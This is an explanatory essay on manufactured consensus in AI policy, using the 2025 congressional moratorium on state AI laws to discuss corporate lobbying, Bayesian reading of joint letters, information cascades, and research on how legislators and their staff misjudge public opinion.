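# Manufactured Consensus and Forecasts of AI Policy

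## What manufactured consensus is and which judgements it affects

Manufactured consensus is agreement that looks broad and independent but that an interested party has organised, paid for or selected. In AI policy the agreement is usually among companies, and forecasters, journalists and legislators tend to read it as a sign of what will become law, and sometimes of what should. In June 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were lobbying through a trade body for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*. The House of Representatives had passed the measure, and for a while it looked as if the Senate might too. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

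The definition doesn't require anyone to lie. A company may believe every word of a joint letter, but its signature may still add little weight if the people who drafted the letter also chose whom to ask and kept quiet about the refusals. Forty signatures then look like forty judgements but may be closer to one. The definition also applies to groups other than businesses. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the advocacy group Demand Progress organised more than 140 civil society groups against the moratorium, and the same questions apply to that total as to a list of companies. The 99 to 1 vote may also be an example of manufactured consensus. Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, says the near-unanimity was a way to save face once the provision was going to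 lose. Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) accepts that account.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He meant leaders' efforts to win public support for a programme the public did not devise. Scholars disagree about whether he recommended the practice. Park (2026), in a review of Samuel Woolley's *Manufacturing Consensus*, groups him with the public-relations pioneer Edward Bernays among writers who often saw propaganda as elitist but necessary. Lippmann's chapter reads more like a warning, since he says that faith in spontaneous popular wisdom leaves people open to "forms of persuasion that we cannot verify".

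Herman and Chomsky, in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), shifted attention from leaders to the news media. Their "propaganda model" describes a set of filters, including concentrated ownership and dependence on advertising, through which money and power shape what counts as news. Woolley's *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023) is about the use of bots (automated accounts), sockpuppets (real people behind false identities) and paid influencers to create an illusion of popularity. Park describes a last step in which journalists report a trending topic as if it measured public feeling and so spread it further. Woolley spent over eight years interviewing and observing the people who do this work, but he did not try to count their output. Park objects that readers therefore cannot easily compare the scale of these campaigns with that of genuine movements.

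The difference between consent and consensus matters for a forecaster. Consent concerns what people think of a policy, while consensus, in Woolley's sense, is what each person believes everyone else thinks. A campaign can therefore persuade an onlooker that everybody favours a policy without persuading anybody that the policy is good. Corporate agreement about AI seldom needs bots to create this impression, because the signatories are real companies, but in both cases a reporter or analyst treats the visible support as a measure of actual opinion.

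### Agreement that looks alike from outside

Companies in the same business face the same laws and can reach the same view without consulting one another. Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Obsolete compares the submissions and shows that their terms differed. OpenAI wanted preemption together with a purely voluntary national framework. Google wanted a unified framework for the most advanced models, and Meta asked to override only those state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda. Amazon complained of a "patchwork" of state rules without quite asking for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it.

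Differences like these are mild evidence that the firms wrote separately. Lippmann wrote, "Programs do not invent themselves synchronously in a multitude of minds." He thought people who live through the same events may develop similar feelings, but those feelings do not determine a particular policy. Ten companies could easily come to dislike fifty sets of rules independently, but if all ten proposed the same number of years and the same list of exceptions, somebody probably circulated a draft. The evidence is only mild because firms can coordinate and still vary their wording. Also, a political consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the measure had begun as a coordinated effort by technology companies.

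Open coordination is ordinary. It becomes manufactured consensus when someone presents a joint position as a set of separate judgements. TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, openly represented them when it asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards exist. It would be wrong to count that request as a separate endorsement by each member. Anthropic's own submission had not asked for preemption, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called the moratorium that reached Congress "far too blunt an instrument". Microsoft's submission also left preemption out, but the company belonged to Incompas, a trade body that AppleInsider describes as lobbying for the moratorium on its members' behalf. None of the four big firms would comment, and an outsider could not tell from the lobbying alone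 whether Microsoft wanted the moratorium or merely belonged to a body that did.

Some agreement is fabricated, or has a sponsor the audience does not see. The extreme cases are fake accounts and front groups, which are organisations that pose as independent while an undisclosed interest funds or directs them. Milder cases are more common in this field and harder to classify. American Edge, a lobbying group to which Meta has given tens of millions of dollars, told Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements supporting the moratorium. According to Obsolete, its recent advertisements featured American manufacturers, one of whom warned against letting China get ahead. The manufacturer may well have meant it. But a viewer who does not know about Meta's money will still think the advertisement represents the view of American manufacturers, and will be wrong about who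 decided to air it.

A headline saying that "industry backs" a bill fits any of these situations. So do the usual forms in which agreement appears:

- **Joint letters** turn one draft into many names, and say nothing of those who declined to sign.
- **Trade associations** turn many members into one statement, with the dissenters and the indifferent inside it.
- **Coalitions**, often with a name made for the occasion, put companies, think tanks and local businesses behind a single bill.
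- **Voluntary pledges** have several firms promising the same thing on the same day, sometimes a thing they already do.
- **Commissioned polls** let the sponsor choose the wording and decide whether to publish.
- **Campaign money** lets a handful of donors spend in dozens of races, which from a distance resembles a broad political current.

### Whether a policy will pass and whether it is reasonable

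A reader of such a headline may want to know whether the policy will be adopted or whether it is reasonable. The same agreement can be good evidence on one question and almost no evidence on the other.

Agreement among companies can be a reason to expect a policy to be adopted even if none of them knows anything about its merits. Their lobbying may win votes, or their lobbyists may have counted votes and backed a measure because it was already going to pass. A bill also faces one less obstacle if the firms that would normally resist it support it. Agreement is evidence that a policy is reasonable only if the companies know something relevant and would have taken a different position had the facts been different.

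Supporters of the moratorium said that state AI laws form a conflicting "patchwork". Obsolete's reporter publicly asked them for examples of state laws that cannot both be obeyed, and Chilson replied that state legislation contains 57 different definitions of AI. That number is relevant to the cost of compliance, which companies are well placed to know, but it does not show that a company obeying one state's law must break another's. Chilson gave no example of such a conflict. A reader judging the policy should take the cost seriously and treat the claimed conflict as unproven, but someone forecasting the vote could ignore the exchange, because the outcome depended on whether four Republican senators would join the Democrats.

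Evidence can also change how good a policy looks without changing how likely it is to pass. Suppose engineers at several rival laboratories, with nothing to gain, report that a test required by a proposed bill misses the failures it is meant to catch. That would be a strong reason to think the requirement is a bad one. But the bill's chances of passing might not change at all if the chair of the relevant committee had no plans to take it up or already had enough votes.

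### Base rates, odds and likelihood ratios

How much an agreement should change a forecast depends on a comparison, shown below with small, invented numbers.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases, leaving aside anything particular to the present case. If 5 of 100 comparable bills became law, the base rate is 5 per cent. The *odds* express the same fact as a ratio of successes to failures, here 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

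Now a joint letter from industry appears in support of a new bill of this kind. Suppose that such letters had also appeared for 3 of the 5 bills that passed and for 19 of the 95 that failed. The letter turned up 60 per cent of the time among the successes and 20 per cent of the time among the failures. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the outcome will happen than if it will not, so here it is 60 divided by 20, or 3. The rule for combining the two (Bayes' rule) is a multiplication:

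odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 3 gives 3 to 19. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts the odds into a probability of 3 out of 22, or about 14 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since 22 of the 100 bills had letters and 3 of those 22 passed.

The letter has nearly tripled the bill's chance of passing, but the bill will still probably fail. The common mistake is to conclude that a bill with a letter will probably succeed because most successful bills had one. This ignores the 19 bills that had letters and failed, which are easy to overlook because few people write about letters supporting failed bills.

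The same letter can also be used to judge whether the policy is reasonable. A reader with no view on this starts at even odds. The signatories would save money under the policy whether or not it served the public, so they would probably have signed in either case, say with a 55 per cent chance if it is reasonable and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, which raises the reader's probability from 50 per cent to a little over 52.

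A likelihood ratio can also fall below 1, in which case the evidence lowers the odds. Corporate backing may sometimes have this effect, because a longer list of companies in favour gives legislators who dislike special treatment for large technology companies a reason to vote no. Some Republicans opposed the moratorium on those grounds, and after the vote the Republican governor of Arkansas, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated the result as a way to "take on big tech", The Markup reported.

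### How a US bill becomes law, and where it stops

The base rate depends on how far a bill has already travelled. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) warns that many bills do not follow the textbook sequence, but the sequence shows who can stop one. A member of either chamber introduces the bill, and it normally goes to a committee there. After that:

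| Stage | What has to happen | How the bill stops |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair selects it from far more bills than the committee can handle; members amend it in a "markup" and vote to send it to the full chamber | The chair never takes it up |
| House floor | Majority leaders schedule it; it needs two-thirds under a fast procedure without amendments, or a simple majority under terms that the Rules Committee proposes | Leaders leave it on the calendar, or the votes are missing |
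| Senate floor | Three-fifths of senators, usually 60, vote to end debate ("cloture"); a simple majority then passes it | Forty-one senators decline to end debate |
| Agreement between chambers | Both pass identical text, by trading amendments or through a joint conference committee | The chambers cannot settle on one text |
| President | The president signs it, or leaves it unsigned for ten days, Sundays excepted, while Congress is sitting | A veto, which Congress can override only by two-thirds in each chamber, and rarely does |

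All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. A bill that runs out of time must start again in the next.

Supporters must get a bill through every stage, so an industry united against a bill has an easier job than an industry united for one. The same show of agreement therefore deserves a different likelihood ratio in each case. A scheduled markup may also be more informative to a forecaster than another page of signatures, because committees seldom hold one unless they expect the proposal to win a majority there.

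Budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills about taxes and spending, lets the Senate pass a bill without the 60 votes needed for cloture. The Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have too little to do with the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, judges which those are. Supporters of the moratorium took this route by tying it to federal broadband money. Many insiders expected the parliamentarian to reject it, but she cleared it on 21 June 2025. Hendrix (2025), in *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*, wrote the next day that the path was "procedurally clear", subject to negotiations over the rest of the bill. He was right about the procedure, but Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) pointed out that both chambers still had to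 approve the text and that senators of both parties had already raised concerns. The ruling lowered the number of votes the moratorium needed from 60 to a bare majority, but its supporters still had to secure that majority, and any senator could offer an amendment to remove the provision.

The push for preemption continued after the moratorium failed. By June 2026 Congress had a growing number of proposed frameworks for regulating AI, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described another, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Support from both parties is a better start than the moratorium had. But a draft comes before the first row of the table, so its base rate should come from other drafts, most of which never reach a vote, however many companies welcome them.

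## How a few judgements come to look like general agreement

An open letter with forty signatures can carry about as much information as one with two, even if nobody arranged it to produce a particular result. This can happen when people decide one after another, see what earlier people chose, and reach a point where each copies the last and ignores their own information. Economists call this an *information cascade*. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the standard model, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a related one the same year.

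### The cascade, one person at a time

Suppose a proposed policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and people must endorse or reject it in public, one after another. Each person has a *private signal*, a piece of evidence that nobody else can see, which points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Everyone wants only to be right, and everyone can see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

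Ann goes first. She has nothing but her own signal, so she follows it, and anyone watching can work out what it was.

Bob goes next. If his signal agrees with Ann's choice, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and in this version of the model he tosses a coin.

Suppose Carol has seen Ann and Bob endorse the policy. Ann's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bob's has a lower one, because he may have tossed a coin. Having seen Ann endorse, he endorses a good policy 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 70 per cent of the time, a ratio of 8 to 7. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 12 to 7, or 63 per cent, that the policy is good. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, the odds fall to 8 to 7, or 53 per cent, and she still endorses. She would also have endorsed with a favourable signal, so nobody can infer her signal from her choice. Dan,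 who comes next, therefore faces the same odds as she did, and so does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their choices cancel, and Carol is in the position Ann was in at the start.

Carol's endorsement and every later one have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so a reader who sees ten endorsements in a row should be 63 per cent confident that the policy is good. A reader who mistook them for ten independent signals would raise 1.5 to the tenth power and arrive at 98 per cent.

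The chance that the whole line settles on the wrong answer follows from what Ann and Bob can do. Assume the policy is in fact good:

| Ann's and Bob's signals | Chance | Both endorse | Both reject | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 36% | – | – |
| Ann right, Bob wrong | 24% | 12% | – | 12% |
| Ann wrong, Bob right | 24% | – | 12% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 16% | – | 16% | – |
| Total | 100% | 48% | 28% | 24% |

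After two people, then, there is a 28 per cent chance that a mistaken cascade has begun. There is a 24 per cent chance that nothing has begun and the process starts again with Carol and Dan, who have the same 28 per cent chance of going wrong. Adding up all the fresh starts gives 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or about 37 per cent. With *p* for the accuracy of a signal, the general formula is

chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

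and at *p* = 0.6 it gives 0.56 ÷ 1.52, which is the same 37 per cent. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten people have gone by without one is below a tenth of a per cent.

So people late in the line are right 63 per cent of the time, barely better than the 60 per cent they would manage alone. Together, the people in line have enough evidence to do far better. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, calculate that someone who could see eight people's private signals would be right 71 per cent of the time, and someone who could see 152 would almost never be wrong.

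Breaking ties by coin toss accounts for part of the risk of a wrong cascade. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula that covers other ways of breaking ties. If everyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 31 per cent, because Bob's choice then reveals his signal.

A well-informed leader can make matters worse. Suppose Ann's signal is right 61 per cent of the time and everybody knows it. Bob and everyone after him will then defer to her whatever their own signals, so the whole line is right 61 per cent of the time instead of 63. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), mentions a remedy from the ancient Hebrew high court, where the judges voted in inverse order of seniority. Some US Navy courts do something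 similar today. An organiser who wants a long list of names has the opposite incentive and will go to the most respected company first.

In Banerjee's model, by contrast, people choose a point on a continuous scale, and only the exact right point earns a reward. Some people have no signal, and those who have one cannot tell whether it is perfectly accurate or pure noise. Copying an earlier person's exact choice might earn the reward, while choosing a point close to it almost certainly won't, so early choices can attract everyone else even if they are wrong. When near misses are also rewarded, a continuous scale usually prevents cascades, because each person shifts a little towards their own evidence and later people can see the shift. Companies can only sign a letter or decline to. Separate submissions, such as those that OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote for the AI Action Plan, are more informative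 because they let each company show how far it agrees.

### What breaks a cascade

However long the line grows, its choices rest on no more evidence than Ann and Bob supplied. A single unfavourable public report, no more reliable than one person's private signal, would cut the odds of 12 to 7 down to 8 to 7. The next person with an unfavourable signal would then put the odds below even and reject the policy, so choices would again depend on private evidence. In this example, even a report that is right only 54 per cent of the time would have this effect.

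The possibility that the right answer has changed can also stop people from copying those before them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the right answer is redrawn at random just before the 101st person chooses. That person should go back to relying on their own signal. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, later choosers then switch to the opposite choice a little over 9 per cent of the time, although the right answer changes only 5 per cent of the time.

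A New Mexico village of 84 maize growers may be a real case. Hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and it can serve only as one because nobody knows what each grower privately thought in 1946.

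### What people do in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what private information each person has, because the experimenter hands it out. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, drew balls from one of two urns and privately showed each of six participants one draw, which pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made copying rational. But participants copied less reliably than the theory predicts. Those whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

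Cascades rarely last in long lines of people. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people. A cascade started in every sequence but lasted to the end in only 25, including 8 of the 116 sequences with 40 people. The people who broke from a cascade held a signal that contradicted it 84 per cent of the time, so their choices gave useful information to those behind them. When a line switched from one answer to the other, it usually switched from the wrong one to the right one.

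Studies disagree about how much people over-weight their own evidence. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own evidence, or signal, only when the odds of its being wrong were better than 2 to 1. A rational person would do so as soon as the odds passed even. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, re-ran the analysis on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, nearly all from the same experiments. They replaced Weizsäcker's estimates of how accurate the signals were with the true figures, which seems right, since participants had been told those figures and were reasoning from them. They still found a bias, but a smaller one. When following others was the better choice, participants did it 60 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis. When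 their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92 per cent of the time. De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, found that people give their signal too much weight only when it contradicts what they already believe, and about the right weight when it confirms it.

This stubbornness helps everyone else because it keeps making private evidence public. It also makes a long unbroken run of agreement among real people better evidence than a long run in the model. But outsiders benefit only if they can see the people who disagree, and a joint letter does not show them.

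### Why onlookers count the same evidence twice

People who resist copying others may still misjudge how much others have copied. Enke and Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Four computers each produced an independent, noisy estimate of the number of items in an imaginary container. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly, plus reports from three intermediaries. In the control group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of computers B, C and D. In the other group, each intermediary first averaged its computer's estimate with A's, and participants knew this.

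In a worked example from their 2013 working paper, the computers produce 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess is the plain average, 7.75. Participants in the correlated group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because each of the other three numbers had been averaged with computer A's 12. Those four reports average 9.88, and anyone who takes that average gives computer A five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. Participants could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic, by doubling each report and subtracting 12.

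Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the repetition, to 1, for someone who took every report at face value. Their appendix puts the median at 0.68 for the 47 people who saw correlated reports and 0.05 for the 47 who did not. Tripling the payment for accuracy made no real difference (0.65). Some participants corrected fully and others hardly at all. In a simpler version of the task the median fell to zero, and prompting participants to think about the underlying signals also helped a great deal. So most people can make the correction, but they do not notice they need to when the structure is moderately complicated. A forecaster reading a week's coverage of an AI bill faces a far more complicated structure than these participants did, and nobody tells the forecaster which reports share a source.

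In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) ran six experiments in which people estimated how widely a group held an opinion. Hearing the opinion several times from one member raised the estimate, much as hearing it from several members did, even when participants knew that only one person was speaking. They favour the explanation that a repeated opinion comes to mind easily, and people mistake that ease for a sign that many hold it.

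Readers can be as convinced by several reports of one source as by independent reports, even when the reports name their evidence. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave participants articles about an economic policy and asked how confident they were in its effects. The favourable articles rested on several independent primary sources for some participants and on a single one for others. Across the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, the two groups were equally confident. This held even when participants had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

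### When it is reasonable to trust a repeated source

People are not always wrong to trust several separate sources no more than one source repeated. Four economists who publish separate studies of a tax may well have used the same government data, and a reader who assumes so has no reason to trust four studies much more than one. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, suspected that participants did not believe the "independent" sources were independent. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, they first repeated the Yale experiment with a fictional tax policy and got the same result. When they then made the independence of the sources plain, participants trusted agreement among independent sources more than repetition of a single source.

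A second defence is that repetition can be a kind of endorsement. If four reporters each looked at everything available and chose to rely on the same study, their choice is some evidence of the study's quality, although philosophers disagree about how much a dependent witness can add. This defence applies only if the reporters were free to choose differently, so it doesn't cover four newspapers that printed the same press release.

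Neither defence fully justifies Yousif's participants, who had said that independence mattered and then ignored it. But Agranov and colleagues have recently shown that agreement can be useful even when it contains no new evidence. Their participants, in groups of eight, guessed the colour of an urn over 20 rounds. Everyone could see the whole group's signals, which were right 60 per cent of the time. In some groups, people could also see each other's earlier guesses, which added nothing a careful person could not work out from the signals. Those groups guessed correctly about 5 per cent more often and agreed with one another more. They did better whether the tally of signals was close or lopsided, but they relied on other people's guesses almost only when it was close. Mistakes were most common then, and the guesses of others corrected some of them.

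The result suggests that some kinds of agreement are useful even among people who share the same evidence. Ten analysts who have read the same bill have no more facts about it than one, but they are less likely to miss a clause. However, the result depends on conditions that a joint letter seldom meets. Everyone in the experiment could check the raw evidence, participants earned money only for being right, and nobody chose which guesses to display. In another version of the experiment, where people saw others' guesses but not their signals, groups of eight did no better than groups of four.

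An older experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), which Agranov and colleagues describe, shows how the same habit can do harm. People made choices in groups of four, after seeing what earlier groups had chosen. Because each group had already responded to the one before it, participants had to avoid counting the same information twice, which sometimes meant going against the crowd. Hardly anyone did this, and on average participants would have earned more by ignoring the others' choices. An outsider faces much the same problem when companies join a letter in batches.

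### Saying what one does not think

In all of this, people honestly report their conclusions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people instead express a view other than their own because of social pressure, which he called *preference falsification*. Carol, in the cascade, sincerely believes the policy is probably good, whereas someone falsifying a preference thinks it is bad and endorses it anyway to avoid standing out.

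Public opinion of this kind can look solid and then collapse. Suppose ten companies privately dislike a position that their trade association has taken. One will object whatever the others do, a second will object once one company has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. After the first company objects, the others follow one by one. But if the second company waits for two objectors instead of one, nobody follows the first, and an outsider sees a lone dissenter in an otherwise united industry, even though all ten companies still privately dislike the position.

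The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the AI moratorium may be an example of this. If Neil Chilson is right that senators who had supported the provision joined the majority to save face, the margin is very weak evidence of how many senators wanted the moratorium, and a poor guide to a later vote on a similar measure.

Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined the two mechanisms in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a claim circulates widely, it becomes easier to recall and so seems more plausible. More people then repeat it, some because they now believe it and some because doubting it has become awkward, and this makes it even easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, officials or businesses who start this process on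 purpose "availability entrepreneurs". One of their main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. They argue that alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond what the evidence of harm supported and helped bring about the federal Superfund law of 1980.

They chose cases in which they thought the public had overreacted, so their examples cannot show how often such cascades mislead. The same process can spread true or false claims, for any side. In the moratorium debate, opponents of state laws could repeat "patchwork" and the other side could repeat "Big Tech". Either phrase could make a problem easy to picture without anyone measuring it.

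### Companies that sign one after another

Bikhchandani and colleagues listed the conditions they looked for before treating a real event as a cascade. A joint letter from companies meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | A letter that companies sign |
|---|---|
| People choose in sequence and see earlier choices | Holds if the organiser shows each company the names so far |
| Each person weighs private evidence against what others did | Holds in part: a company knows its own compliance costs but may never have studied the wider effects |
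| People watch what others do and do not discuss it | Often fails, since companies share trade associations, law firms and lobbyists |
| Nobody punishes dissent or gains from numbers | Often fails, since a lone refusal attracts notice and a long list protects everyone on it |

The largest difference comes from an assumption missing from the table, that the policy is worth the same to everyone. In the simple model, this makes Ann's choice a clue to what Carol should do, but companies want different things from the same law. A rule that suits a firm selling models in fifty states may not help a firm that operates in one. A company may also sign a letter that its own experts think is mistaken if the policy would save it money.

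Interests also make agreement last longer. A dozen firms that signed only because a respected firm signed first could all withdraw after one critical report, whereas firms that each expect to save money will stay until the savings are in doubt. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, reproduced an intermediate case in the laboratory. They rewarded participants for giving the same answer as others, and substantial cascades formed. Companies that sign mainly to be seen with the rest of the industry are in this position, and a forecaster should expect them to leave together.

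A letter also leaves out refusals, whereas Carol can see rejections as well as endorsements. Suppose an organiser asks forty companies to sign, each with an independent signal that is right 60 per cent of the time, and each answers honestly. A good policy will collect about 24 signatures and a bad one about 16. A letter with sixteen names would look the same whether the organiser had asked sixteen companies or forty. Yet sixteen signatures from sixteen companies would be overwhelming evidence that the policy is good, while sixteen from forty would be evidence against it, at odds of about 26 to 1.

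## How legislators, journalists and forecasters read corporate agreement

Readers of a joint letter from companies often have questions other than whether the signatories are right. A legislator wants to know what voters at home think of the bill, a reporter has to decide whose opinions belong in the story, and a forecaster wants to know whether the bill will pass. Agreement among companies gives each of them an easy but partial answer. Researchers have measured the resulting mistakes fairly well for legislators and less well for journalists and forecasters. They have hardly tested whether a pessimistic forecast can itself cause a bill to fail.

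### What legislators think their voters want

Members of Congress cannot poll their districts on every bill, so their staff count letters and calls, meet local people, follow local news and read polls that interest groups supply. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) tested how accurately staff judge local opinion. In August 2016 the researchers asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the senior aides who advise members on how to vote, what share of people in the member's district or state supported each of five proposals. Only 9.6 per cent of those invited replied, a total of 101 aides from 91 offices. The researchers then compared the aides' guesses with estimates of actual local opinion, made by adjusting large national surveys to the mix of people living in each place.

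| Proposal | Actual support across districts | How the aides erred |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73% to 95% | 91% of aides guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide | 50% to 82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Higher minimum wage | 57% to 90% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low; Democrats erred the same way on average, but by less |
| Infrastructure spending | 72% to 86% | The same pattern as for the minimum wage |
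| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 39% to 69% | Every Democratic aide guessed too low and nearly every Republican too high |

According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, Republican aides overestimated support for the conservative position by 20 to 49 points, depending on the issue, and Democratic aides by 5 to 11 points on every issue but health care. Neither long experience nor a close election made aides more accurate. Republican aides who expected their boss to win by only two points misjudged local opinion on background checks for gun purchases by about 43 points.

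Some of this may be arithmetic. If 85 per cent of a district supports background checks, a careless guess has far more room to be too low than too high, and on four of the five issues the liberal position was popular nearly everywhere. On health care, where opinion was closer to even, the errors differed by party. Aides also tended to assume that voters agreed with them. The gap in estimated public support between aides who favoured a proposal and those who opposed it ranged from 17 points on infrastructure to 36 on guns.

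Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups made larger errors in estimating public opinion, and so did aides whose members took a larger share of their campaign money from the industries concerned. The infrastructure result doesn't fit the idea that these aides mistook what companies wanted for what voters wanted. The US Chamber of Commerce backed infrastructure spending, so aides who confused the two should have overestimated public support for it, yet nearly all the Republicans underestimated it. The survey also could not separate business groups from conservative ones, because most of the business groups in it took conservative positions.

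### Two experiments on the same aides

Because these are only correlations, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues built two experiments into the survey. One dealt with a question that aides might not answer honestly. Half of them saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business or union representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list with a fifth item, "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". Nobody had to say which items they had counted. The first group averaged 2.84 and the second 3.30, which implies that about 45 per cent of aides would have picked the fifth item.

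That figure has a standard error of 27 points, so the data fit anything from almost no aides to almost all of them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues at one point describe it as the share who changed their opinion after a contribution. But the question was only whether aides had gained a new perspective from talking to a contributor, which could be innocent.

The other experiment bears more directly on corporate agreement. Aides imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters, whether they supported the bill, how similar their wording was and who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 per cent of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of the constituency, compared with 34 per cent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 per cent for letters from members of a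 non-profit citizens' group. More than a third of the aides who saw the non-profit letters called them "not at all" representative.

The aides discounted organised letters from one source but not from another. They had little reason to do so, because companies organise letters too. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues quote a telecommunications lobbyist who said that recruiting workers to write in let the lobbying team tell a member how many employees the company had in the district. The experiment had only 17 to 36 aides in each group, and the researchers had not registered their predictions beforehand, so the gap between 62 and 34 per cent could well shrink in a larger study.

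### How far the finding extends

State politicians make similar mistakes. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians and candidates in 2012 and 2014, and compared their guesses about opinion in their districts with actual opinion on nine issues. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, by more than 20 points on issues such as gun control. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought that their constituents opposed it by three to one. Politicians' estimates were still higher in districts where conservative positions had more support.

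Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. But Pilet (2023) found the same conservative bias in most of 866 politicians from Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, where American patterns of contact do not apply. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) report that later research has not supported the contact explanation, and argue that part of the error comes from how researchers ask the question. They asked nearly 800 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left–right scale and to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The conservative bias was half as large in the drawings. That test concerned general ideology, not particular policies, so it does not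 show that the 43-point error on gun checks would also have halved. Still, a forecaster should treat the largest published errors as an upper limit.

Exposure to better-off groups still seems to matter. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, studied two decades of surveys of Swedish members of parliament (MPs). When white-collar voters disagreed with the majority of a party's supporters, its MPs were about 12 points less likely to identify the majority view correctly. The drop was 18 points for MPs who never had contact with blue-collar unions and just under 12 for those who had contact once or twice a month. Frequent contact with businesses appeared to make the drop larger, although the evidence was weaker.

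Pereira also tried to correct the mistake. In 2018, two weeks before Switzerland held two referendums, 2,917 local officials predicted how their municipality would vote. Some of them first guessed how many residents belonged to certain groups, such as foreign citizens or supporters of a particular party, and then saw the true figures. Without this exercise, officials correctly predicted the majority side about 72 per cent of the time. The exercise raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on a widely debated proposal about international law and by about 3 points on an obscure one about cows' horns, though the smaller gain may have been chance. The gain across both votes was 5 points. Pereira's introduction gives the benefit as 4 to 9 points, but the upper figure seems to be the 6.4-point gain restated as a percentage of the starting accuracy. A second exercise, which also warned officials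 against assuming that voters agreed with them, did no better than the first.

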